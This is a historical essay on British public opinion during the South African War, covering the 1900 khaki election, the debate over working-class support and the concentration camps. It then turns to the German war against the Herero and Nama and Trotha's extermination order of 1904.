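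The volunteers came from several classes. *Re-staging Mafeking in Muswell Hill* describes the militia as working-class and the Volunteer Force as drawing more on skilled artisans. Two new units, the Imperial Yeomanry and the City Imperial Volunteers, were more solidly middle-class. The regular army also recruited more than 72,000 men from 1900, most of them workers. Some historians have suspected that men enlisted because they needed a job, which is plausible for labourers in a bad winter but much less so for City clerks. Stephen Miller, who has studied the recruits, rejects a purely economic explanation and stresses patriotism and the wish for adventure.

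The rush to enlist came after three British defeats. Men who volunteered in January 1900 may have wanted to save the army from humiliation more than they wanted the Transvaal's gold for the empire. The University of St Andrews' *Support for the War* similarly argues that even some people at home who thought the war wrong could not accept that Britain might lose it. Publics often become committed in this way to wars they might not have chosen.

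People at home gave an estimated £6 million to war relief funds, including more than £2.9 million for the widows and orphans of the dead. The Daily Telegraph, a London paper that supported the war, raised £254,800 with a "Shilling Fund" for these families. London districts held carnivals for the fund, with decorated carts and people in costume. By August 1900 the carnivals had raised £37,259, including more than £6,000 from St Pancras.

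The carnivals attracted people who disagreed about the war. Conservative, Liberal and radical clubs all helped to run them, and unions of railwaymen, painters and costermongers (street traders) marched in the processions. At the first meeting in St Pancras, a member of the London County Council said that he had not come "to talk politics in any shape and form". The state made no legal provision for soldiers' dependants until 1901, so a woman whose husband died in South Africa depended on charity. People could give money for her children without supporting the war, whereas a donation to Governor Eyre's defence implied support for him.

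People who donated through the war's best-known fundraising song did not necessarily support jingoism. Kipling wrote the poem "The Absent-Minded Beggar" for the Daily Mail, and music halls passed round a collection bowl while performers sang it. The University of St Andrews puts the proceeds at £340,000. In the poem, Kipling mocked people who shouted patriotic slogans and did nothing for the soldiers, so someone could give generously because he was tired of jingoism.

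### The attacks on the war's opponents

Crowds attacked people who opposed the war, and neither relief nor charity explains why. Two new organisations led the opposition. The South Africa Conciliation Committee consisted mostly of middle-class intellectuals who wanted a negotiated settlement. The Stop-the-War Committee was louder, and its leading figure, the journalist W. T. Stead, denounced the war as a scandal against Christianity. Their enemies called them all "pro-Boers". Violence forced David Lloyd George, then a young Liberal MP, to abandon several public meetings. In the days after Mafeking Night, small groups attacked businesses they suspected of pro-Boer sympathies or that had not joined the festivities.

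These attackers endorsed the war more clearly than the crowds of 18 May had, since they were punishing people who disagreed with it. But there were far fewer of them, and nobody knows how many people sympathised with them. As in 1878, the violence also frightened opponents into silence. A shopkeeper who hung out a flag after a mob had broken his neighbour's window might have been a patriot, or he might just have been afraid that his own window would be next.

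Some opponents of the war spoke out. Women in the peace movement argued that militarism helped to keep women oppressed. The Manchester Guardian opposed the war throughout, while the Daily News and the Daily Chronicle changed their positions during it. John Burns, a popular Battersea MP with roots in the labour movement, condemned the war but praised the soldiers and claimed that England had traditionally protected peace and liberty. He evidently thought it unwise to let only the war's supporters appeal to patriotism.

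### Hobson's explanation of the crowds

The economist J. A. Hobson covered the developing crisis in southern Africa for the *Manchester Guardian* in 1899. He came home with Samuel Cronwright-Schreiner, a leading pro-Boer, and the two toured Yorkshire and Scotland to speak against the war. According to the Liberal Democrat History Group's *England Objects to the Treaty of Versailles, June 1, 1919*, the rough treatment of pro-Boers helped lead Hobson to write *The Psychology of Jingoism* (1901). In that book and two others from the same years, he tried to explain how a few rich men could get a whole country to want a war.

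Hobson's explanation starts with the owners of the South African mines, above all Cecil Rhodes. They wanted a government in the Transvaal that would be better for business, and only the British army could give them one. They therefore needed what Hobson called "an adequate motive-power" to move the British government and people. In Hobson's account, which Potter (2014) sets out in *Jingoism, Public Opinion, and the New Imperialism*, the mining capitalists financed political agitation against the Transvaal government and bought up newspapers in South Africa. Because a few owners controlled many papers there, one false story could appear in several towns and look as if several reporters had confirmed it. London papers then reprinted it as news.

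Hobson thought London editors had little reason to resist. In *Imperialism* (1902), which Imperial & Global Forum's *Why should we still study J. A. Hobson's Imperialism?* (2015) quotes at length, he argued that financiers in the City of London owned part of the press and influenced the rest through advertising, on which newspapers depended for their profits. He added that sensational policies naturally appealed to the cheap press. He accepted that greed and excitement did not explain all support for the empire, because a considerable minority genuinely wanted to spread Christianity and reduce suffering abroad, though he considered most of them ignorant of history and psychology.

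The last part of the theory concerns the readers, who Hobson believed had lost much of their independence of mind in industrial towns, where crowded and nervous lives made them crave excitement. Violent rumours spread through streets and public gatherings by "quick contagion". He was shocked that English men and women had suddenly developed a fanatical desire to hack at men whose name they had hardly known a year earlier. On this account, a clerk might have doubted a report of a Boer outrage when he read it alone, but not once everyone around him was shouting about it.

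The theory had obvious appeal after Mafeking. The Daily Mail, founded in 1896, cost a halfpenny and was selling almost a million copies a day by 1900. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, supposedly called it "written by office-boys for office-boys". Other critics of the war also blamed the press. Ramsay MacDonald, the future Labour prime minister, accused the Daily Mail of "telling lies about the flogging of British women and children". The lies he alleged resemble the false stories of mutilated survivors in 1857.

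But the Daily Mail also printed crime stories, fiction and fashion, and people buy papers to read about a war even if they dislike it. The paper's motives may also have been simpler than Hobson thought. Jean Chalaby, a historian whom Potter cites, argues that mass-market papers liked the empire because it was a safe subject. Strong opinions about domestic politics would always offend some readers, but few readers knew or cared enough about distant countries to object. If so, the Daily Mail would have backed the war to sell papers, and the mine owners would not have needed to bribe anyone.

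Krebs agrees with Hobson that the press manufactured much of the excitement, but she finds a strong bias against the working class in his account, which treats workers as the people whom the newspapers deluded. The crowd on Mafeking Night was mixed. Reid was an educated journalist who knew exactly how the newspapers worked and despised the popular ones. All winter he had described "the public" as a gullible group of other people, but when the news arrived he wrote "we" and "us" and was as excited as everyone else. His reaction counts against the idea that jingoism was confined to ignorant city workers, though it fits Hobson's point about contagion.

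Potter disputes another of the theory's claims, that an excited public pushed the government into war. He argues that Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, and Alfred Milner, Britain's high commissioner in southern Africa, wanted to end the Transvaal's independence for their own reasons. They used the newspapers to win support for the policy. Chamberlain did not feel that the public was driving him towards conflict and, if anything, thought it had too little enthusiasm for the empire.

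Hobson was also generalising from an unusual case. In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and the two countries' newspapers accused each other of provoking a war. The French withdrew and no war followed. Potter finds that commentators then praised "the people" for resisting the jingoes, as they had after Britain and the United States quarrelled over Venezuela's border in 1895. Much the same public read the same newspapers in all these crises. On his account, 1899 differed mainly because Chamberlain and Milner wanted to crush the Transvaal.

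Potter's case about the start of the war is strong, but the public may still have affected what came later. The government needed soldiers, money and votes to continue the war. British enthusiasm helped to supply soldiers after Black Week, and the government sought votes in the general election of autumn 1900.

### The election of 1900

Salisbury's Unionist government called an election for late September and October 1900, when the war looked almost finished. The Unionists were an alliance of Conservatives with Liberals who had left their party over Irish home rule. People called the contest a khaki election, after the new colour of army uniforms, and the term is still used for elections that a government holds to benefit from a war.

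The government's main slogan was that every seat it lost would be a seat gained by the Boers or, in some versions, sold to them. Lewis Baston, who writes about British elections, attributes the line to Chamberlain, while the University of St Andrews attributes it to Salisbury. Readman (2001), in *The Conservative Party, Patriotism, and British Politics*, examined 49 surviving pamphlets and leaflets from the Conservative campaign. Thirty-four dealt with South Africa, foreign policy or the armed forces, and at most 14 with domestic subjects. Their titles included "Radical Enemies of their Country" and "Radical M.P.s Advising the Enemy".

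The Unionists won 402 of the 670 seats in the House of Commons, or 60 percent, giving them a majority of 134. According to the University of St Andrews, Salisbury's side received 2.43 million votes and its opponents 2.1 million, or about 54 percent to 46. If one in fifteen of the government's voters had switched sides, the totals would have been roughly level.

Many men had no chance to vote because nobody stood against the local candidate. Baston counts 243 seats won this way, more than a third of the House, of which 163 went to Unionists, 58 to Irish Nationalists and 22 to Liberals. About two in five Unionist MPs therefore took their seats in 1900 without anyone voting for them. The national vote totals probably understate support for the Unionists, because parties tended to leave a seat uncontested when they expected to lose it. But the uncontested seats are better evidence of the Liberal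 Party's weakness than of what voters thought of the war. To gain a majority of their own, the Liberals would have had to win 313 of the 382 seats where they faced an opponent.

The war was one reason for that weakness. Liberal Imperialists broadly supported it, while others in the party opposed it. The leader, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, tried to find a middle position, but the party never agreed on a policy. A voter who wanted to end the war therefore had no alternative government that promised to do so. If his local Liberal was an imperialist, voting against the government would not have registered as a protest against the war.

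The geography of the results fits Hobson's theory fairly well. If he was right, enthusiasm for the war should have spread more easily in cities full of newspaper readers than in villages. Baston reports that most of the Liberals' gains came in smaller towns and rural areas, while the Conservatives did best in places with growing industry, gaining Middlesbrough and Reading, for example. But Baston attributes many of the Liberal gains to Nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England, who disliked both the war and the government's record. Unionists also won most of Scotland's seats for the first time since 1832, and it seems unlikely that Scottish crowds had suddenly become more suggestible than English ones.

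Salisbury was uneasy about his own election victory. He could not remember another party winning two elections in a row with majorities of more than 130. He hoped the causes were temporary but wondered whether the extension of the vote had reached "a layer of pure combativeness" in the population.

### Did workers support the war?

Hobson assumed that the war was popular and asked why. The historian Richard Price questioned whether it had been popular with workers at all in *An Imperial War and the British Working Class* (1972), which has a chapter each on working-class institutions, the khaki election and the jingo crowd. According to *Re-staging Mafeking in Muswell Hill*, Price found considerable opposition to the war in working men's clubs and trade unions. He thought the enthusiasm for victories and for enlisting came from the lower middle class. He attributed the Unionist victory to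 a long drift away from the Liberals and to candidates who campaigned on much more than the war.

Salisbury's two big victories, in 1895 and 1900, support Price's argument. The Unionists won by a similar margin both times, and they dominated London almost as completely in 1895, when there was no war in South Africa, as they did in 1900. The war may therefore not have changed many votes.

However, a government that had been in office for five years would normally expect to lose ground. No party had won two general elections running since 1865. Baston notes that the real surprise was the Conservatives' net gain over their position at the end of the previous parliament, by which time they had lost some seats at by-elections. The war may have won the election by preventing the usual losses, an effect that a comparison with the 1895 results would not show. The Liberals' disarray could also have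 prevented those losses.

Price also argues from turnout in the 1900 general election. It was 75.1 percent, the lowest of the eight general elections between the franchise reform of 1884 and the First World War. He takes this as a sign that many voters were apathetic, because workers gripped by the war would surely have come out to vote for it.

Readman objects that Price assumes low turnout means apathy. Men also stay at home when they think the result is certain, and with Pretoria taken and the Liberals divided, it looked fairly certain. A Liberal who supported the war might have stayed away because he couldn't bring himself to vote for either party, which would make his absence a sign that the war mattered to him. Others were ill, had moved away or were in South Africa with the army. If Würzburger's estimate for Germany held in Britain too, such normal causes would explain about a third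 of the missing voters. The turnout figure is therefore very weak evidence of how people felt. It would be more useful to know whether turnout fell most in working-class districts or in seats where one side was sure to win.

The leaflets Readman cites are strong evidence that the Unionists wanted voters to think about the war. Price and several later historians held that Unionist candidates owed much to domestic issues, and some candidates did campaign on them. In North Lambeth, for example, F. W. Horner wanted to restrict immigration on the grounds that immigrants took bread from the mouths of the starving poor. The historian Richard Shannon also pointed out that the Conservatives' handbook for speakers had no chapter on the war. Readman answers that the handbook explains the omission by saying that everyone already knew the war's history.

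A voter could have received four leaflets about the Boers and still based his vote on his rent. The party's organisers presumably knew something about what won votes, since they had local agents and their jobs depended on winning. But they may also have printed patriotic leaflets because the government had little else to boast about.

Comparing the results of pro-war and anti-war Liberals is a better test of whether the war affected votes. *Re-staging Mafeking in Muswell Hill* reports that in London, imperialist Liberals suffered far smaller swings than opponents of the war. John Burns, who opposed it, almost lost Battersea to an unimpressive Unionist. If London's voters had cared only about rents and wages, it is hard to see why they would have punished anti-war Liberals more. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups may have stood in different sorts of district. But Burns held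 on, and few pro-Boer MPs lost their seats. The University of St Andrews attributes this to their record as social reformers, which mattered more to voters who faced poverty and unemployment. Both findings can be true if the war moved a modest share of votes and most of the pro-Boers had majorities large enough to survive it.

The clubs Price relied on are also weaker evidence than they look. Readman quotes a club magazine of October 1900 on the radical working men's club in South West Ham, whose members discovered after the election that they had been sheltering "several wolves in sheep's clothing", men who were proud to admit that they supported the Conservatives. A club could pass a resolution against the war while some of its members said nothing and voted Conservative.

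Most historians who have written about this since 1972 have rejected Price's conclusions, and I think the evidence mostly supports them on the campaign and the volunteers.

Price was right about something narrower, that a landslide in seats and a noisy crowd do not show what a docker in Stepney felt.

Historians also disagree more broadly about how much the empire mattered to British people. John MacKenzie and the historians who followed him have documented how thoroughly it filled everyday life, from biscuit tins and advertisements to schoolbooks and the music hall. They argue that people who had grown up with these images were ready to support an imperial war. Bernard Porter disputed this work in *The Absent-Minded Imperialists* (2004), arguing that it used the word "imperialism" so broadly that it lost its meaning, and that few people outside the elite took a serious interest in the empire.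 A year later, Andrew Thompson took a middle position, arguing that interest varied by period, region and social group.

Some people at the time would have agreed with Porter. The novelist H. Rider Haggard, a keen imperialist, complained throughout the 1880s and 1890s that the British ignored their empire, and Chamberlain shared his worry. Krebs likewise warns that people could see images of the empire everywhere without supporting it. But a man could want the British army to win without caring about the empire or knowing where the Transvaal was, especially if his brother was serving in the army. Porter's argument therefore weakens the claim that the public was deeply imperialist more than the claim that the war was popular in 1900.

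### What voters had approved by October 1900

British voters in 1900 approved a war against two white republics that had declared war first and now seemed beaten. Africans outnumbered whites in the land the armies were fighting over, but they were marginal to the debate in Britain. Supporters and opponents of the war both invoked Africans' rights, and Krebs notes that neither side's appeals did Africans any good.

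The election gave the government several more years in office and removed any immediate threat from Parliament to its conduct of the war. Most voters thought the fighting was nearly over, so they were not judging how the army should fight guerrillas. They had not yet heard of the camps in which the army would confine civilians after burning their farms.

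## How the British public responded to the concentration camps, 1901–1902

By the time the South African War ended in May 1902, the British army had burned about 30,000 Boer farmhouses and confined the families in camps, where tens of thousands of people died. News of the deaths reached Britain while the camps were still filling up, so Britons could object to the war's methods while still supporting the war.

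### From burned farms to camps

The University of Pretoria's *Concentration camps in the South African War* traces how the policy developed. In March 1900, after taking Bloemfontein, Lord Roberts let Boers return to their farms if they swore an oath of neutrality. About 20,000 did, roughly a third. The rest kept fighting and began attacking railway lines that summer. In June Roberts ordered his troops to burn the homestead nearest to each attack. In September he extended the order to every homestead within 16 kilometres and told them to destroy crops and kill or remove livestock. Lord Kitchener, who succeeded him in November, cleared whole districts whether or not anyone had attacked a railway there.

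The army first set up the camps to protect Boers who had taken the oath, since Boer commanders were calling them up again. The first two opened in September 1900. But the burning of farms was making more and more women and children homeless, and the army brought them in too, mostly against their will, on ox wagons and in open railway trucks. These families eventually outnumbered the oath-takers and their families by seven to three. At first the army gave smaller rations to families whose men were still fighting. David Lloyd George told the Commons that a child under six in such a family got no flour, a third of the usual milk, and no meat on five days a week.

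The army put Black Africans in 66 separate camps to stop the Boers from getting food from them and to obtain the men's labour.

### How many people died

The official count of deaths in the white camps is 27,927. In *A tool for modernisation?*, the historian Elizabeth van Heyningen (2010) considers it inaccurate and works from the camps' monthly reports instead. Muller (2013) mentions considerably higher recent estimates in *The pain of Boer camps*, a review of van Heyningen's later book. About four in five of the Boer dead were children, according to World History Encyclopedia's *British Concentration Camps in the Boer War*.

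The death toll in the Black camps is less certain because most of their records no longer exist. Van Heyningen gives 14,154 known deaths and thinks the true figure may be at least 20,000. South African History Online's *Emily Hobhouse reports on her findings regarding concentration camps* puts the toll at more than 18,000.

The death rate in the white camps peaked in October 1901 at 344 per thousand a year, which means that about one inmate in 35 died that month. Glasgow's rate that year was 21 per thousand. At Brandfort the annual rate reached 1,166 per thousand in October, and nearly one inmate in ten died that month. Measles was the most common cause of death. In the Transvaal camps it caused more than 40 percent of deaths, and pneumonia came second.

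### How the news reached Britain

Emily Hobhouse, an English welfare campaigner, went to South Africa to distribute money from a relief fund. In January 1901 she found 2,000 women and children living in terrible conditions at Bloemfontein. The authorities would not let her travel further north. When she returned to a camp after a few weeks away, she found that new arrivals had overwhelmed any improvements the staff had made.

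When Hobhouse returned to London, she found that people knew little about the camps. In her own account, *June to December*, she recalls a prominent newspaper editor who thought there was only one women's camp, somewhere near Cape Town. On 4 June she described the conditions to St John Brodrick, the secretary for war. She also met Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the Liberal leader. The British Library's *Methods of barbarism* says this meeting prompted his speech at Holborn, in London, later that month, in which he accused the government of waging war by "methods of barbarism". Her report came out a few days later.

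By then the government's own figures were alarming. In early May Brodrick had reported 284 deaths in the Transvaal camps since the start of the year, and on 17 June he reported 336 in a single month. A newspaper had published a list of the dead in one camp, and Kitchener confirmed every figure.

How much ordinary readers learned about the camps depended on which newspaper they read. London had no anti-war daily until January 1901, when Lloyd George persuaded the Quaker cocoa manufacturer George Cadbury to buy the Daily News (Morgan, 2002, *The Boer War and the Media*). The Manchester Guardian and other Liberal papers reported Hobhouse's findings in full. The Times largely dismissed reports of the deaths and, when it acknowledged them, blamed Boer mothers for knowing too little about hygiene and nutrition.

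### What the Commons debated, and how it voted

On 17 June 1901 Lloyd George forced a debate on the camps, recorded in Hansard's *Motion for Adjournment* (1901), but he could not attack the policy of farm burning that had filled them. A government supporter had put down a motion on farm burning for an unknown future date, which under House rules stopped anyone else from raising the subject. Campbell-Bannerman complained that there was "a barbed wire fence around the House of Commons" as well as around the camps.

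Brodrick defended the camps mainly as a military necessity. He said Roberts had trusted Boers to keep their oath, but many had gone back to fighting, and their farmhouses had then supplied the enemy with food and information about British troops. He argued that if the government released the women, some would starve and others would help to prolong the war. He also blamed the Boer men, saying they had left the British to look after their families.

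Opening the debate, Lloyd George had already argued that even if the war was just and the camps necessary, the army had failed to prepare despite knowing for months that it would be clearing the country. A medical officer had found some of the maize meal at one camp mouldy and unfit for people to eat. The wife of a British military governor was appealing to Americans for warm clothes for the children. These points seriously damaged Brodrick's case, because military need could not explain mouldy food, even if it might explain why the army removed families from their farms.

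The defence that blamed Boer habits was weaker. Brodrick told the House that a mother had given a raw carrot to a child with dysentery, who died four hours later. Van Heyningen accepts that many Boer families had poor sanitation and that some mothers smuggled unsuitable food to typhoid patients. Pretorius (2010), in *The white concentration camps of the Anglo-Boer War*, objects that she relies heavily on reports by camp officials, who had a strong motive to blame the inmates. He points out that some children couldn't reach the high toilets and that some adults were too ill to walk to them. Some mothers surely made mistakes, but they were forced to nurse sick children in crowded tents.

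Brodrick was right that disease was causing the deaths, and doctors in 1901 had no treatment for measles. But crowding spread measles, and the army was still bringing in more families.

The House rejected Lloyd George's motion by 253 votes to 134. According to a cable in New Zealand's Gisborne Times (*House of Commons*, 1901), fifty Liberal Imperialists abstained, including H. H. Asquith, Sir Edward Grey and R. B. Haldane. Even if all fifty had voted against the government, it would have won by 253 to 184.

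In his speech, Haldane distinguished the war from its methods but still refused to oppose the government. He called the death rate a very grave subject and said enlightened opinion probably considered some of the farm burning a mistake. But he believed Britain had to win, and he thought words like "barbarous" would only encourage the Boers. Campbell-Bannerman had been careful to accuse the system and not the soldiers, but this did not satisfy the members of his own party who wanted to finish the war first.

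### The attacks on the critics

Hobhouse had expected the English to respond as soon as they understood the facts. But she remembered government supporters shouting down Herbert Lewis, a Liberal who tried to describe the suffering, and wrote of "the cold cruelty of that indifferent House". Much of the press ridiculed her as a meddling spinster, and Kitchener called her "that bloody woman". In July she spoke at public meetings around Britain, and the government refused to let her go back to the camps. New Historian recounts that she sailed anyway in October and that the authorities quickly deported her.

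On 18 December 1901, Lloyd George went to speak at Birmingham Town Hall, in the home city of Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary. A huge crowd surrounded the building and smashed its windows, and he escaped disguised as a policeman. At least one man died in the disorder.

The Birmingham riot is good evidence that hostility to the war's opponents was still intense, but not that the rioters approved of the camps. It took place six months after Hobhouse's report and two months after deaths in the camps peaked. But Lloyd George had opposed the war from the start and had made personal attacks on Chamberlain, who was enormously popular in Birmingham. Either could have motivated rioters who had no opinion about the camps.

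### Support for the war, tolerance of the camps

Morgan believes that opinion in most of England and Scotland strongly favoured the war until mid-1901, when Hobhouse's findings had an immense effect. Lord Spencer, a leading Liberal, said her report had created "a profound feeling of compassion throughout the country". William Redmond, an Irish Nationalist, told the Commons that the mass of English and Scottish people were sick of the brutality. Both men opposed the government, and nobody measured how many people agreed with them. Morgan also notes the overwhelming majority of newspapers supported the war to the end.

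There is therefore strong evidence that the public endorsed the war, but the evidence that it endorsed the methods is mixed. Most MPs who voted in June 1901 knew the death rates and protected the government anyway, and Brodrick openly defended the decision to hold the women. But the government's defenders mostly denied the deaths, minimised them or blamed someone else. They called the inmates refugees and promised that conditions were improving. Ministers would have had little reason to do this if they had thought the public wanted Boer children to die. Many people probably accepted the camps for the sake of winning and preferred not to look closely at what happened in them.

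There is little sign that Britons demanded harsher methods as they had in 1857. The closest Brodrick came was to say that the army's mistakes had come from trusting too much in the benefits of humane treatment, and in the same speech he promised the inmates medical care.

### How much of the improvement the critics achieved

The critics' clearest success came before the June debate. Brodrick angrily denied their first allegations that the army was giving less food to the children of men who were still fighting, but he stopped the practice when he found that the allegations were true. Redmond was probably right that this would not have happened without the questions in Parliament.

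After that, progress was slow. On 27 June Brodrick told Hobhouse that women with friends or money elsewhere could leave, unless there was "some military objection". She later called this a paper concession. Brodrick would not limit the number of people entering the camps, and in July he turned down three offers of relief workers, although there were nearly 40 large camps. The government did appoint a commission of six women under the suffragist Millicent Fawcett, which South African History Online's *16 July 1901* describes as a response to the public outcry. One of its members had already criticised Hobhouse, and some people suspected a cover-up.

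Meanwhile the death rate rose, averaging 247 per thousand a year in the white camps from July 1901 to February 1902. At that rate, more than 10,000 of the 63,000 people Brodrick had counted in the camps in June would have died within eight months, and the real number was higher because the camps were still growing. At Mafeking, where measles broke out in August, the overworked doctor thought there was enough work for five doctors, but when he asked for help he was told that larger camps managed with one. Some children there had not seen a doctor for a week or more when they died.

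In November 1901 Lord Milner, the high commissioner, took over the camps from the army. He recruited perhaps 50 doctors and more than 100 nurses from Britain. By February 1902 the death rate in the white camps had fallen to 69 per thousand, a drop of 80 percent from October.

Pretorius gives much of the credit for the fall in deaths to Hobhouse, who in his view practically forced the government to appoint the Fawcett commission, and to the commission's recommendations. But the epidemic would have subsided to some extent anyway. Van Heyningen finds that deaths generally peaked earlier in camps that opened earlier, as one would expect if measles spread through each new population until few children were left to infect. Fewer families were also arriving by 1902. Still, death rates stayed high for much longer in badly run camps such as Bethulie, so competent doctors and administrators mattered.

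Criticism at home therefore deserves much of the credit for the reforms, but how much it contributed to the fall in deaths is uncertain. If the government had accepted Hobhouse's offers of help in July, it would probably have saved many more people. Despite the criticism, the camps stayed open, and the war continued until the Boers surrendered.

### The camps for Black Africans

Van Heyningen cites an estimate that about as many Black people as white people ended up in the camps. The Black inmates had far worse food and shelter, yet their deaths attracted almost no attention in Britain. In the June debate, Lloyd George and Campbell-Bannerman mentioned Africans only to deny that they had threatened Boer women. Even Hobhouse largely neglected the Black camps.

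Lack of news partly explains why the British public paid less attention to the Black camps than to the white ones. Boer women could write letters and petitions, and many had relatives in Cape Colony who spoke up for them. *The South African War as humanitarian crisis* (2016) describes how sympathisers across Europe sent comforts to the white camps. Few outsiders saw the Black camps. Pretorius notes that nobody put the names of the Black dead on gravestones, which he attributes partly to most of their families being unable to write.

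But people in Britain could have asked about the camps for Black Africans, as John Ellis asked about the white camps throughout the 1901 parliamentary session. The critics' appeals may explain why they didn't. Lloyd George told members that they would better understand a Boer whose home had been burned if they thought of him as an Englishman. Ellis asked them to imagine soldiers sweeping up the inhabitants of part of Chelsea. Both wanted their listeners to see the Boers, white Protestants whom Britain hoped to make loyal subjects, as people like themselves. Morgan describes a common British view that Boers were fit for freedom and that Black Africans were close to savages. The appeals were politically effective, but they did nothing for African families whose huts the army had burned.

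Deaths in the Black camps peaked in December 1901, two months later than in the white camps. Van Heyningen suggests this may be because the Black camp system started later, so the delay alone does not prove that the reforms did not reach Black inmates.

In January 1906 the Liberals won a huge majority under Campbell-Bannerman, and Lloyd George was in his Cabinet. Denouncing the camps had evidently not ruined either man's career. But the result doesn't show that voters had come to regret the camps. One of the most prominent campaign issues was "Chinese slavery", the use of indentured Chinese labourers in the Transvaal's gold mines. Some people objected to the labourers' treatment, while trade unionists objected to cheap non-union labour and warned that employers might bring Chinese workers to Britain next. Liberal cartoonists drew the labourers with pigtails and narrow eyes to alarm voters.

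## The war against the Herero and Nama, and what Germans at home knew of it

In January 1904, less than two years after Britain's war in South Africa ended, Germany went to war in neighbouring German South West Africa. By March 1907, when the Kaiser declared the war over, tens of thousands of Herero and perhaps 10,000 Nama were dead. Germans at home could learn how the army was fighting from soldiers' letters, Reichstag debates, an official history and a best-selling novel. All of these had appeared, at least in part, before the election of January 1907.

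### Land, debt and the rising of January 1904

The Herero kept cattle in the centre of the colony, and the Nama lived further south. Both peoples signed treaties with the German Empire in 1885. Harald Kleinschmidt points out in Eckl, Häussler and Akawa's collection *Genocide in Colonial Namibia* (2024) that neither treaty gave Germany any territory. The Herero resisted selling their land outright until 1897, when rinderpest, a cattle disease, killed most of their herds. Many families then bought food and goods from German traders on credit. When they couldn't pay, traders took their remaining cattle or pressed their chiefs to sell land. In 1903 the governor, Theodor Leutwein, gave the traders a year to collect old debts. He hoped to end the abuses, but traders rushed to seize cattle before their claims expired.

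On 12 January 1904 Herero fighters under their paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, rose against the Germans. Within days they had killed about 120 people and burned many farms. Samuel had told his men to spare women, children and missionaries, and nearly all the dead were men.

Leutwein wanted to defeat the Herero and then negotiate. In February he wrote to Berlin that they must become "politically dead", with no government of their own, but he opposed killing them all because the colony needed their labour. After several indecisive battles, Kaiser Wilhelm II gave the command to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, who had fought in East Africa and China. The Reichstag had no say in the appointment. Accounts differ on whether the General Staff, the army's planning body, or the Kaiser's military cabinet proposed Trotha, as Grawe notes in *The Prusso-German General Staff and the Herero Genocide*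 (2020).

### The Waterberg and the order of 2 October

By August several thousand Herero fighters had gathered with their families and cattle at the Waterberg, a plateau in the north of the colony. Trotha attacked on 11 August with about 1,500 men, 30 artillery pieces and 14 machine guns. He hoped to surround the Herero and force them to surrender, and the army had built camps for 8,000 prisoners. But the Herero broke out to the east and fled into the Omaheke, a dry part of the Kalahari. German troops chased them from one waterhole to the next until the end of September, when the soldiers could go no further. Trotha then closed off the desert behind the Herero.

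On 2 October Trotha issued a proclamation telling the Herero that they were no longer German subjects. He accused them of cutting off the ears and noses of wounded soldiers and offered 5,000 marks for Samuel. His troops would shoot any Herero they found inside the colony, "with or without a gun, with or without cattle", according to the translation in *General Lothar Von Trotha Extermination Order against the Herero*. He would no longer accept women and children, but would drive them back to their people or have them shot at.

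*Lothar von Trothas Vernichtungsbefehl (2. Oktober 1904)*, in German History in Documents and Images, reproduces an explanation that Trotha added for his own troops. He expected the order to mean that soldiers took no more male prisoners, but he did not want cruelty to women and children. He expected them to run away if the soldiers fired over their heads twice, but the desert was the only place they could go.

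At dawn the next day, soldiers hanged several Herero prisoners in front of about 30 others, including women and children. According to Executed Today's *1904 Herero prisoners at the command of Lothar von Trotha* (2013), they then read the proclamation aloud in Otjiherero, the Herero language, gave the survivors printed copies and drove them into the Omaheke desert. According to *The great General of the Kaiser*, an authentic text of the order is in the national archives of Botswana, across the desert, though some writers have denied that the order existed.

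Trotha told Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, in a letter of 4 October that he believed the Herero nation must be destroyed or, if that was impossible, expelled from the country. A few writers argue that he meant only to break its military power or frighten it across the border. Jonas Kreienbaum, in a chapter of Eckl and colleagues, replies that by October Trotha was having Herero men shot and writing openly about driving the Herero to places where they would die. Kreienbaum finds that historians now hardly dispute that this was genocide.

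Scholars still disagree about when the genocide began. Jeremy Sarkin thinks the Kaiser probably gave Trotha a verbal order before Trotha left Germany, and Jürgen Zimmerer argues that Trotha arrived already intending to annihilate the Herero. Isabel Hull dates the genocide to mid-September, when the pursuit was failing and Trotha had women and children chased from the waterholes. Matthias Häussler dates it later still, to October, when Trotha realised that most of the Herero could neither reach British territory nor survive in the desert, and carried on anyway.

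If Hull or Häussler is right, nobody in Germany could have endorsed the extermination in advance, because it grew out of a failing campaign 8,000 kilometres away. People at home might still have contributed to it indirectly. Susanne Kuß, a historian of Germany's colonial wars, thinks officers feared losing face in Berlin if they had no victory to report. Häussler argues that Trotha was ashamed of failing to deliver the triumph he had promised, and that his shame turned to rage. George Steinmetz gives prestige a much smaller role. Even on Kuß's account, Trotha probably worried more about the Kaiser and other generals than about newspaper readers.

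### Who had the order withdrawn, and why

Trotha's letter took weeks to reach Berlin. On 23 November Schlieffen wrote to Bülow, the chancellor. He agreed with Trotha that the war was a racial struggle, but doubted that the army could finish it in the way Trotha proposed. He concluded that the Herero would have to be persuaded to surrender, which they would not do while the army threatened to shoot them.

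Bülow wrote to the Kaiser the next day, asking him to overrule Trotha. He argued that exterminating the Herero was un-Christian and inhumane, and that the army could not do it. He added that the colony's farms and mines needed Herero labour, and that extermination would damage Germany's standing among civilised nations. The Kaiser hesitated, and Bülow had to write again on 30 November. On 9 December the General Staff telegraphed new instructions to Trotha, nearly ten weeks after the proclamation. In January Trotha complained to Bülow that "Whoever is silent seems to agree", apparently because nobody in Berlin had objected sooner.

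German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha’s Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)* states that the order caused a public outcry in Germany and that Wilhelm II then rescinded it. There was eventually an outcry, but the dates of the letters suggest that it didn't cause the withdrawal. Schlieffen, Bülow and the Kaiser settled the matter among themselves in 16 days, and their letters are enough to explain the decision without pressure from the public or the press.

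Bülow may still have considered public opinion. His fourth argument was about reputation, mostly abroad. He also depended on the Reichstag for money, and its members had already heard that German soldiers were killing prisoners. An experienced politician could foresee that the Social Democrats would use a written order to shoot every Herero against the government. So the public's expected reaction probably influenced Bülow, but it didn't force him to act, and the need for labour and the military failure would have given him strong reasons anyway.

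The withdrawal saved lives, and Kreienbaum treats it as evidence that civilian checks in the German Empire, though weak, could still stop the extermination. But Grawe points out that the army kept the Omaheke closed, so many Herero continued to die of thirst. Schlieffen and his staff also continued to defend Trotha against critics in the government and the public. Grawe argues that they shared his views about annihilating the Herero and wanted to protect the army's prestige after unexpected losses.

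### The Nama war and the camps

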